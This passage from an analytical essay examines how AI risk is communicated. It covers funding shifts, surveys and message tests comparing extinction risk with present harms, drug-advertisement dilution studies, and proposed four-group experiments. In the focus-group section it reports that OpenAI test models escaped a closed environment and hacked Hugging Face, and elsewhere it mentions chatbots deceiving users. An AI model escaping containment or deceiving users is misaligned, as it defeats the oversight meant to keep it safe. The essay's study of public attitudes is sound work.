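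The grant figures are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

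So the warnings did not cause an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so these grants may have been under discussion before the warnings. The figures also don't show what other donors did, or whether money for existential risk grew faster.

The best evidence of displacement comes from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that other international and national processes were already dealing with those problems. That division is reasonable if those processes get as much of ministers' time, but a summit attracts leaders and news coverage that a routine meeting does not.

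Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms but do little about existential risk, so a regulator with few staff might have to choose which problem to work on.

### Both on the agenda in late 2026

By autumn 2026, both kinds of risk were political issues. The resignation post from Anthropic drew over 110 million views, and Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. Long before then, Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. Political Wire reported that on 3 November voters sided with opponents of data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures on the subject. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to commit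 to keeping AI under human control.

Two months of alarm about extinction therefore did not stop Americans from voting on a local, present concern. That counts against the strongest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which people concerned about extinction ignore every other issue. However, campaigners usually have to qualify a measure for the ballot well before election day, so many of these campaigns probably began before September. The results show that voters still cared about data centres, but they do not show whether new campaigns had become harder to start.

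The votes and the speech also came from different institutions, and a county deciding on a building project doesn't use the same hours or staff as a prime minister addressing other governments. Competition is more likely within a single institution, such as a legislature with time for only one AI bill. A researcher could test for it by comparing the hearings, staff and money that the institution gave to each kind of risk before and after September. If catastrophic risk received more, the researcher could then check whether the increase was taken from work on present harms or from business unrelated to AI.

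Data centres may hold public attention unusually well because residents can see the buildings and read their electricity bills. Someone rejected by a hiring algorithm may never learn why, so algorithmic discrimination could lose official attention without anyone noticing, even as opposition to data centres grows.

Burnham's call to keep humans in control is evidence that concern about catastrophic risk has reached the top of a government, but a speech takes up very little legislative time. As in the AP-NORC poll, keeping humans in control could also refer to everyday decisions. Whether the call diverts attention from present harms will depend on which meaning the British government acts on.

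## Which AI risks move people to act?

In tests so far, people say they are most willing to act on AI risks close to ordinary life, such as lost jobs, danger to children and environmental damage from data centres. Extinction came last in both of the main tests, one American and one British. The published scores only compare it with other dangers, so they don't show that people are indifferent to it. Both tests came before the warnings of autumn 2026.

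### From concern to action

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. This measures worry more directly than asking whether people are concerned. 72% worried only a little or not at all. Because the question covered all of AI's negative effects, probably fewer than the remaining 28% actively worried about extinction. But people may worry little from day to day about most public problems, and the poll didn't ask about other issues for comparison. Daily worry may also have grown since 2023.

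AI has usually had little salience, or prominence in people's minds relative to other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In The Argument's 2026 survey, AI ranked low even among voters who thought extinction likely.

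AI has ranked low even among possible causes of extinction. In the 2023 American poll, 4% picked it as the most likely cause and 42% picked nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes without giving them a list. About 9% named AI and 58% named climate change.

Issue rankings may understate how much people care about present harms. A woman who fears that AI will take her job may tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* (2026), which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, links concern about AI to issues voters already care about and to vote switching. Fear of extinction doesn't fit under a familiar issue in the same way, so a low ranking for AI is probably a better measure of the priority people give to extinction than of the priority they give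 to jobs.

In a funding proposal on the fundraising website Manifund, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls the distance between concern and participation a "mobilization gap". Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to close this gap. But warnings about present harms had not produced a mass movement by mid-2025 either. The Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests over harms such as wrongful arrest through facial recognition were still scattered and local. The lack of a mass movement therefore doesn't show that extinction is the weaker message. Researchers would have to test the messages against each other to find that out.

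### Choosing the best and worst message

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public over AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each question showed four messages at random, and respondents chose the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

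Pollsters call this best-worst choice, or maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to turn the choices into a score is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

A message that appeared 3,500 times and was chosen as most compelling 1,100 times and least compelling 750 times would score 0.10. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the totals of each are equal across all 18 messages, and some messages must score below zero even if all of them are persuasive.

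Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method stops people from calling everything important, but it doesn't record how strongly they feel. Suppose one man would probably sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, though he would be slightly more likely to sign after the jobs messages and slightly less likely after the extinction ones. His neighbour would never sign anything, but finds the jobs messages the least silly and the extinction ones the most. Both would make the same choices in the test. Extinction's last place therefore doesn't show whether it moves many people or hardly anyone.

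Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health, so catastrophic risk as a whole did not come last. They appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This fits the polls in which Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

With only three messages per theme, one poor message can pull down the average. This happened to mental health, where respondents disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero. Extinction might also have scored better or worse with three different messages.

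People are also poor judges of what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 trial in which people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them to join climate action. When researchers tested the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told them what to do worked better. Seismic's winning theme, jobs, also calls for some caution. Participants in its focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

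### What people would do in Britain

Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in March 2026, in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The Lab had planned to have different people read about different harms and then give them a chance to do something about AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so if one argument's readers end up more willing to act than another's, the argument is the likely cause.

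ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, a July 2026 article that includes the Lab's summary, reports that the trial covered 11 arguments. Environmental harm increased willingness to act the most, scoring 100 on the Lab's index. Jobs scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and extinction came last at 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled the index to its strongest argument. If so, extinction's 14 is a score relative to environmental harm, not the percentage of readers who would act.

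The trial also offered participants an actual petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes little effort. But that figure covers people who read different arguments, so it doesn't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. Even a breakdown by argument might not show this. If the Lab divided participants evenly, about 315 read each argument, and a gap of less than about seven percentage points between two groups could easily be chance.

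The Lab has some stake in the result. Its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and the July article urges donors to support campaigns against data centres. But the Lab preregistered the trial, which limits the scope for choosing a convenient result afterwards. In a 2025 American experiment, Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulating AI. This supports part of the Lab's finding, though the experiment did not compare those messages with messages about extinction.

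Jobs came first in Seismic's test but well behind the environment in the Lab's. The countries and methods differed, but a simpler explanation is that Seismic didn't test any environmental messages. Jobs might have come behind the environment in America too if data centres had been an option.

The two projects also show that how much people worry about a risk doesn't reliably predict how willing they are to act on it. British participants mentioned jobs most often without prompting, but arguments about jobs were far from the most motivating. In Seismic's five-country survey, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), but in Britain relationships did much less than jobs to make people willing to act.

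### Having somewhere to object

A data centre needs planning permission, water and electricity, and elected officials can often refuse it, so opponents have an obvious place to start. Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. In Seattle, residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council, which then adopted a moratorium on new data centres.

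Such a campaign helped stop a Meta data centre in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The town council approved the data centre in December 2021, although it would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Voters then gave a council majority to a local party that opposed the project, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. By July 2022, Meta had given up on the project.

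Someone who fears extinction has no comparable meeting to attend. Extinction may therefore have done poorly partly because readers could not think of anything useful to do, even if the danger troubled them. The British petition can help test this, because everyone could take the same small step whichever argument they had read. If readers of the extinction argument signed about as often as the rest, the lack of an obvious next step would explain extinction's poor results better than a lack of interest would.

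### Is anger the cause?

Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. People were also more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others they felt responsible for.

The Lab randomly assigned the arguments but not the emotions people felt. People already inclined to protest may simply get angry more easily, in which case making others angry would not turn them into protesters. Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports that attempts to motivate people through negative emotions such as guilt and anger were less effective on average than other approaches. This is compatible with the British result, since a farmer may be furious about a company taking water from her town and still resent a leaflet written to make her furious. But campaigners can't infer from the trial that angrier messages would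 work better.

### Why might extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling more tightly to what they already believe. But the paper's own examples, which both involve death, don't fit this well. It credits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people in 1983 could relate nuclear war to experience,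 because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but it implies that the main obstacle is lack of experience, since the film mobilised viewers despite reminding them of death.

Another proposed barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every year, it is 32 times its original size after five years, but someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat would predict only six times. Psychologists have shown this bias in other settings, and it could well lead people to think dangerous AI is much further away than it is. It is less likely to explain why people doubt the danger altogether, because many people accept that AI will surpass them but don't expect it to kill them. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people,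 but only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

The last barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. A related idea is psychological distance, or how remote something feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. Extinction could seem far off and unlikely, though hardly distant in place, since it would happen everywhere.

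Most research on psychological distance concerns climate change, and the results are mixed. Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025) reports that asking people to imagine a future involving themselves and those close to them motivated action best among the approaches tested. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, cite reviews that found inconsistent effects, and some researchers doubt that most people see climate change as distant at all.

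The letters experiment directly tested the effect of making a danger personal. American parents read a factual climate report, a letter from an imaginary person in 2050, or a letter that AI had written in the voice of their own child in 2050. The letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither kind had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The donation rate was an estimated four percentage points higher after the child's letter than after the report, with an interval from −2 to 10, so a modest benefit remains possible. The analysis also left out the nearly one-third of eligible parents who had not opened both of the futures they were offered, and the parents who remained may have differed between groups.

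Some evidence suggests that vivid stories make people more concerned about AI risks. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI harm. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it more than those built on statistics, and readers also found them more vivid. The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the others came from news reports. A danger that has not happened yet can therefore hold people's attention if they can picture someone suffering from it. However, that story described harm to one person, which is far less than extinction, and the study measured concern rather than action.

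People may also rank extinction last simply because they think it unlikely, rather than because of a psychological bias. Only 9% of Americans in the 2023 poll thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and it makes sense to put more effort into preventing something one expects to happen. But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because most of The Argument's voters who thought extinction likely still ranked other issues higher.

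### When warnings of extinction do persuade

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. The Harvard survey of March 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. The audience heard Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book under discussion and the survey report, speak for about 13 minutes, followed by a longer conversation in which the moderator raised objections. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine gave a higher probability of extinction or severe disempowerment afterwards and none gave a lower one. If reminders of death drove newcomers away from the idea, some of them should have lowered their estimates.

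The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the overall effect. Attendees chose from broad ranges such as 40–60%, so a few people changing range could move the median a long way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that the average rose by about six percentage points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried.

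Among people surveyed before and after a lecture on extinction, strong agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but the survey didn't measure action. People who hate thinking about death probably don't attend such lectures. Another 40 people answered the survey only beforehand, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

A much shorter exposure may also have some effect. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said their concern had increased and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes, and the pilot didn't measure whether anyone acted.

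Some of the people readiest to act already care about both kinds of risk. Seismic sorted its survey respondents into 20 groups and picked out five whose members were more likely to take civic action and were either highly concerned about AI or had jobs exposed to it. One of the five, which it calls "World Guardians", worried about AI decisions in warfare and also about scams, deepfakes and jobs. Its members vote often and sign petitions. Seismic chose the group partly because its members were active, so it shows that people can worry about both kinds of risk and still act, but not that the worry makes them act.

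### Did concern about loss of control fall by half?

Accounts of Seismic's findings differ sharply on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60% in various polls. An advocate wrote online in 2026 that Seismic found it had dropped from 67% to 36% in two years.

Seismic's five-country survey could not have measured that drop, because it ran only once, in June 2025. A two-year trend would require an earlier poll, and differences in wording or countries between the two polls could easily produce a 31-point gap. The steady 60% has better support because it comes from Seismic's own researchers. But they also rely on separate polls instead of one repeated question, and they mention other polls in which concern about AI harms declined.

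YouGov did repeat a question, though it was about the end of the human race rather than loss of control. The results show no general collapse in worry about catastrophic risk, so the halving shouldn't count as evidence that warnings have backfired.

### Do the tests still hold after September 2026?

Domino and Weedon wrote in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) on 23 September that warnings from the leaders of AI companies had dominated mainstream discussion of AI risk for two weeks. Seismic had run its message test 11 months earlier, and Social Change Lab had run its trial six months earlier. The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most recent of the three studies, also finished before those two weeks, on 20 August.

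The warnings could have changed two of the things that seemed to matter in Britain. Extinction may feel closer in time now that the people building AI say they need to slow down. People may also be angrier, because the researcher who resigned from Anthropic gave readers a company to blame, which an abstract argument about superintelligence does not do.

However, the warnings gave ordinary people few new ways to act on the risk of extinction. In November, Americans in dozens of places could vote on data centres, but people whose main fear was losing control of AI had no comparable local vote. The results are therefore weak evidence of which danger voters would have chosen to act on.

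Social Change Lab could find out by repeating its trial with the same arguments and the same petition. It would need to publish the share of readers who signed after each argument as well as the index, because the extinction argument could still rank last even if twice as many people signed after reading it.

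## What happens when one message carries both kinds of risk?

Nobody has shown whether a message about both kinds of AI risk works better or worse than a message about one. Experiments on drug advertisements suggest that adding minor dangers to a list can make the whole list seem less severe. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident can make catastrophe more believable to people who would otherwise dismiss it. But neither the experiments nor the focus groups compared a combined AI message with messages about each risk alone.

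### Three ways the parts could combine

Researchers have mostly tested one kind of risk at a time. Seismic and Social Change Lab compared single arguments, Hoes and Gilardi showed each group one kind of headline, and the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attended a talk about extinction. We can't predict the effect of a combined message from these results, because hearing about one kind of risk could change how people respond to the other.

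The effects of the two risks might add up. If reading about job losses persuades some people to sign a petition and reading about extinction persuades others, a message about both should persuade both groups.

People might average the two risks rather than add them up. An employer who judges applicants by the average quality of their references will be less impressed by two glowing references and a lukewarm one than by the two glowing ones alone, even though the third adds some good news.

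One part of the message might change how believable the other is. A reader who has just learned about a chatbot deceiving its users may find it more plausible that a stronger system could escape control. But a reader who thinks it absurd that AI could cause human extinction may also stop trusting the writer about jobs.

### How minor side effects make a drug seem safer

In the averaging pattern, which psychologists call argument dilution, weaker points make a strong one seem less strong. Earlier experiments had found that irrelevant details could weaken people's judgements, such as whether a suspect was guilty. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, asked whether relevant but minor details would do the same. American drug advertisements were a good test because regulators require them to list side effects,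 which can range from stroke to dry mouth.

In one experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and half heard a 75-second version that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full commercial rated the side effects as slightly less severe, even though it listed the same serious side effects plus those three. Four other experiments with different drugs and formats gave the same result.

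| Drug and format | Severity, serious side effects only (1 to 7) | Severity, serious and minor | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.19 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.41 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.34 |
| Xylopinol, an invented sleeping drug | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

Across the studies, mentioning the minor side effects lowered perceived severity by about 0.29 standard deviations, a small but consistent effect. Inattention doesn't explain it, because people who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard the short one.

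People seem to have given the minor side effects some weight, but much less than the serious ones. The Xylopinol list had four serious side effects, including suicidal thoughts, and two minor ones, headache and dry mouth. If people would have rated each minor side effect at 2 for severity, a plain average of four items at 5.85 and two at 2 would be about 4.6, a fall of nearly 1.3 points. The actual fall was about a quarter of that.

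When Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the serious side effects of Xylopinol in larger, bold red type, the dilution disappeared. People who saw that version gave the full list a severity rating of 5.84, almost exactly the same as the rating for the serious side effects alone.

They also checked whether order mattered. Severity averaged 5.72 when the serious side effects came first and 5.62 when the minor ones did, a difference that could easily be chance. But this is weak evidence that order makes no difference, because only about 200 people took part in the comparison. Judging from the published figures, putting the serious side effects first could have raised severity by as much as 0.38 points, more than the dilution in most of the experiments.

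The paper concludes that listing minor side effects makes drugs more attractive, but the evidence for this is indirect. People who judged a drug's side effects less severe also liked the drug more. But overall, the groups that saw the full lists did not find the drugs significantly more attractive than the other groups did. An advertisement can therefore change how bad a danger seems without clearly changing what people would do about it.

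### Which part of an AI warning is the weak one?

In a list of drug side effects, dry mouth is obviously the weaker item because it is trivial beside suicidal thoughts. For AI, which risk is weaker depends on what the reader is judging. If readers are judging how bad the consequences could be, extinction is the stronger item, and adding biased hiring software might make AI sound less dangerous than mentioning extinction alone would. Extinction is probably the weaker item when they are judging whether the warning is convincing or worth acting on, since it came last in both Seismic's and Social Change Lab's tests. In that case, adding extinction might weaken an otherwise persuasive message about jobs.

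The same reader might find a leaflet about both risks less alarming than one about extinction alone and less convincing than one about jobs alone. Campaigners on each risk would then have a reason to leave the other out.

Dilution may not carry over to AI risk, though. Participants in the drug experiments gave an overall rating of one product's side effects, while people appear to hold separate attitudes to present AI harms and existential risk, so they could become more worried about each without averaging the two. Present harms are also serious, unlike a side effect such as dry mouth, and a reader who is outraged by wrongful arrests won't treat them as minor.

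Most importantly, people who heard the Cymbalta commercial had little reason to doubt that the listed side effects could occur. Many people do doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a present harm can serve as evidence for them. They can infer something about what a more capable AI system might do from one that evades its safeguards today, whereas a patient can't infer from dry mouth whether a drug causes liver failure.

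### The focus groups of summer 2026

Engagious, an American message-testing firm, tested a combined message in two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the firm's dial tests, participants turn a dial or move a slider to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious has run these tests online since 2020, so one group can include people from different parts of the country.

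Engagious reports that one sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and lost privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with a recent incident in which AI models escaped a test.
3. Future problems, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans on its own.
4. Government measures, such as safety testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch".

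The firm had expected that starting with familiar concerns would earn it the credibility to introduce catastrophic risk, but in July that wasn't enough. The script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For August, the firm replaced the three executives with the incident. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that models OpenAI was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, causing limited immediate damage. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious found that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

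If that is right, present harms don't automatically make catastrophe credible. Losing a job to software shows that AI is capable and that companies will use it, but not that AI might disobey them. The Hugging Face incident was much closer to the disputed claim because it showed a small-scale loss of control. It was also a third element of the message, neither an everyday harm nor a catastrophe, so the improvement in August doesn't show that combining the usual present harms with extinction works alone.

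The incident may have persuaded the August groups because it was concrete rather than because it was real. The most compelling story in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was hypothetical. A vivid invented escape might have persuaded them just as well, though it would have given them less reason to change their minds.

### What the focus groups can't show

The firm changed the script in at least three ways between the rounds. It replaced the executives with the incident, and the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. The firm also acknowledged in the new script that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Participants in August brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and admitting the resemblance may have made some of them less skeptical.

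Even the swap involved two changes, so conservatives may have responded better to the August script because it described the incident or because it no longer relied on their trust in three technology executives. A version with both the executives and the incident, or one with neither, would have helped to separate these explanations.

Focus groups are small, and participants hear one another's opinions, so one horrified person can influence the rest. Engagious also did not randomly assign people to the July or August script, and the two rounds involved different conversations. The published summary gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

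The effect of the message's order is also untested, because the summary describes no group that heard about catastrophe first. People may have liked a sequence from current to future problems for its order or simply for its content.

Engagious says in *We solve messaging challenges* that it uses people's reactions to fine-tune a client's wording. This method suits improving a script, because the writer can change everything that seems weak at once, but a researcher who wants to know *why* a script improved has to change one thing at a time.

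Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. One would give citizens more say over data centres, but the others included testing AI systems for risks and requiring companies to report incidents. The August story may therefore have changed what people believed without changing which measures they supported.

Participants had reservations about government in both rounds. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals thought that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them incompetently. Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But the firm itself calls that script's arguments weak, so the safety script was not tested against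 a strong opposing case.

### An experiment with four groups

A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups. A control group would read about something unrelated to AI, a second group would read about present harms only, a third about catastrophe only, and a fourth about both. The researcher would then measure the same outcome in every group, such as the percentage who sign a petition for AI regulation, and calculate the interaction:

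interaction = (both − present) − (catastrophe − control).

The first bracket is the effect of the catastrophe material on people who also read about present harms. The second is its effect on people who read about nothing else. If the two are equal, the interaction is zero and the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects. A negative interaction means the parts weaken each other, and a positive one means they strengthen each other.

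The figures below are invented. In each row, 10% of the control group sign, the present-harms message raises this to 18%, and the catastrophe message raises it to 14%.

| What happens (invented figures) | Sign after reading about both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 22% | (22 − 18) − (14 − 10) = 0 |
| The effects average out | 16% | (16 − 18) − (14 − 10) = −6 |
| One part makes the other more credible | 28% | (28 − 18) − (14 − 10) = +6 |

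A combined message can still be worth using when the interaction is negative. If 20% signed after reading about both, the interaction would be −2, but the combined message would still have produced more signatures than either message alone. Campaigners choosing a leaflet would care most about that comparison, whereas the interaction measures how the parts affect each other. A negative interaction can also arise because the message about present harms has already persuaded nearly everyone willing to sign.

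A researcher comparing a combined text with single-risk texts would have to decide how long each should be. If the combined text is twice as long, it might do better because people spend more time thinking about AI. If all the texts are the same length, the combined one has room for only half as much about each risk. The researcher could pad the single-risk texts with neutral facts about AI to match the longer combined text, although dull padding might weaken their effect.

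To test whether order matters, half of the combined group could read about present harms first and the other half about catastrophe first. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would need its own comparison, because if it appeared only in the combined text, nobody could tell whether the incident or the combination had caused any difference in responses.

With the invented signing rates above, a study would need about 1,070 people in each group, or roughly 4,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of −6. Detecting an interaction of −3 would take nearly 18,000 in total. The smaller study is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment was larger. Repeating that experiment, but replacing the group that read about AI's benefits with one that reads about both kinds of risk, would provide all four groups.

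### What similar studies of health have found

No published study appears to have compared these four groups for AI. According to the Hertie School, Gilardi and Kasirzadeh were among five researchers who called in October 2024 for more research on the stories people tell about generative AI. Studies of health and the environment have come closer to comparing groups like these.

In *Testing front-of-package warnings to discourage red meat consumption* (2021), Taillie, Chauvenet and colleagues showed 1,235 American meat eaters a steak burrito, a chicken burrito and a bean burrito. The steak burrito carried no warning, a health warning, an environmental warning, or both side by side. When asked which burrito was most damaging to their health, 63% of those who saw no warning chose steak, compared with 73% of those who saw the health warning, 60% of those who saw the environmental warning and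 64% of those who saw both.

Adding the environmental warning therefore seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the health warning, but the two may not have interfered with each other. The interaction is (64 − 73) − (60 − 63) = −6 percentage points, and with about 310 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −17 to 5. Taillie and colleagues tested for an interaction and did not find a significant one. None of the warnings significantly changed which burrito people wanted to buy.

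The participants then rated the warnings on bacon, cheeseburgers and other products. The combined warning drew less attention than the health warning alone, which again looks like dilution. But it convinced people more strongly than either single warning that meat increased their carbon footprint. Participants also rated it about as effective as the health warning and more effective than the environmental one. The effectiveness scale covered concern for both health and the environment, which may have favoured a label that mentioned both. This part of the study had no control group, so we can't use it to estimate an interaction between the two warnings.

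*Two Birds, One Stone* (Wolstenholme, Poortinga and Whitmarsh, 2020) used the same four kinds of group in a two-week trial on meat eating among 320 British students. An AI experiment could also last for weeks, which would be closer to how people follow the news than reading five headlines in one sitting is.

Other researchers have studied messages that combine threats that make each other worse. *When Cigarette Smoking Meets COVID-19* (Li, Duong and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which American smokers read about the dangers of smoking, the dangers of COVID-19, how smoking makes COVID-19 more severe, or, as a control, an unrelated subject. The paper cites earlier findings that a combined message produced stronger intentions to quit than one about COVID-19 alone, and stronger intentions to cut down than one about smoking alone. These comparisons suggest that a combined message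 can be more effective than a message about one threat on some measures. But because they leave out the control group, they don't show whether the effects added up or strengthened each other.

The smokers' combined message explained a causal link, which may be why it did well. The burrito labels only placed two warnings side by side. An equivalent AI message would explain how the failure behind a present harm could also lead to a catastrophe. A four-group AI experiment whose combined message only listed both risks could miss the benefit of explaining that link.

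Most studies of linked risks can't isolate that benefit. *Combating climate-induced health threats through Co-Constitutive Risk (CCR) Messaging* tested two messages about how climate change will increase the risk of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. The control group read about the history of baseball, and no group read about a single risk, an omission the researchers acknowledge. Any effect of the messages could therefore have come from the warning about dengue alone.

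Combining threats may also make people feel helpless. Li and colleagues found that smokers who saw both smoking and COVID-19 as serious threats were more fatalistic than the two perceptions separately would predict. Fatalistic smokers agreed, for example, that someone who is meant to get a serious disease will get it whatever they do. Smokers who felt able to protect themselves from COVID-19 tended to be less fatalistic. These are only correlations, and more fatalistic smokers had stronger, not weaker, intentions to quit. But an AI experiment should measure helplessness as well as worry, because a reader who becomes more worried about both kinds of risk might also conclude that signing a petition is pointless.

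## Should communicators present both, and in what way?

People who believe that both kinds of AI risk matter can honestly present them together. The easiest approach to defend is proposing a remedy for both, because the audience then doesn't have to agree on which danger is worse. But someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy can't honestly present both as risks that matter.

### Four strategies

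Some people who fear extinction think campaigners should lead with it. Soares's web page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, which accompanies a book written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives four reasons not to talk about job losses or AI-assisted terrorism instead. Doing so is dishonest, and listeners tend to notice when speakers argue for a concern that the speakers themselves consider secondary. It's also probably unnecessary, because officials are more receptive than campaigners expect. The remedies differ, so government action on deepfakes won't stop companies from building superintelligence. And there may not be time to persuade people in stages.

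The evidence that officials are receptive comes from private conversations. When dinner guests raised AI-assisted terrorism with one elected official, he replied that he was more worried about AI that improves itself and kills everyone, perhaps within three years. A politician who dines with people worried about AI is probably not typical, and extinction came last in the tests on the public. However, MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. The tests on the public used written messages, so they can't show how much a confident speaker would help.

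Other researchers would discuss only present harms. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collect several of their arguments. Mark Riedl warned that focusing on existential threats implies other harms are not happening or don't matter. Ryan Calo thought that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, degrading information and using up natural resources. Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy". For anyone who agrees with Bryson, leaving out extinction is honest. Bristow and colleagues think the likelihood of AI escaping control is one of the most basic disagreements between the two camps, so advice to present both kinds of risk can't suit everyone.

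Engagious tested a third strategy, using familiar present harms to prepare people for warnings of catastrophe. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) similarly argues that once lawmakers have regulated present harms, they can amend those rules to deal with new dangers instead of starting from nothing.

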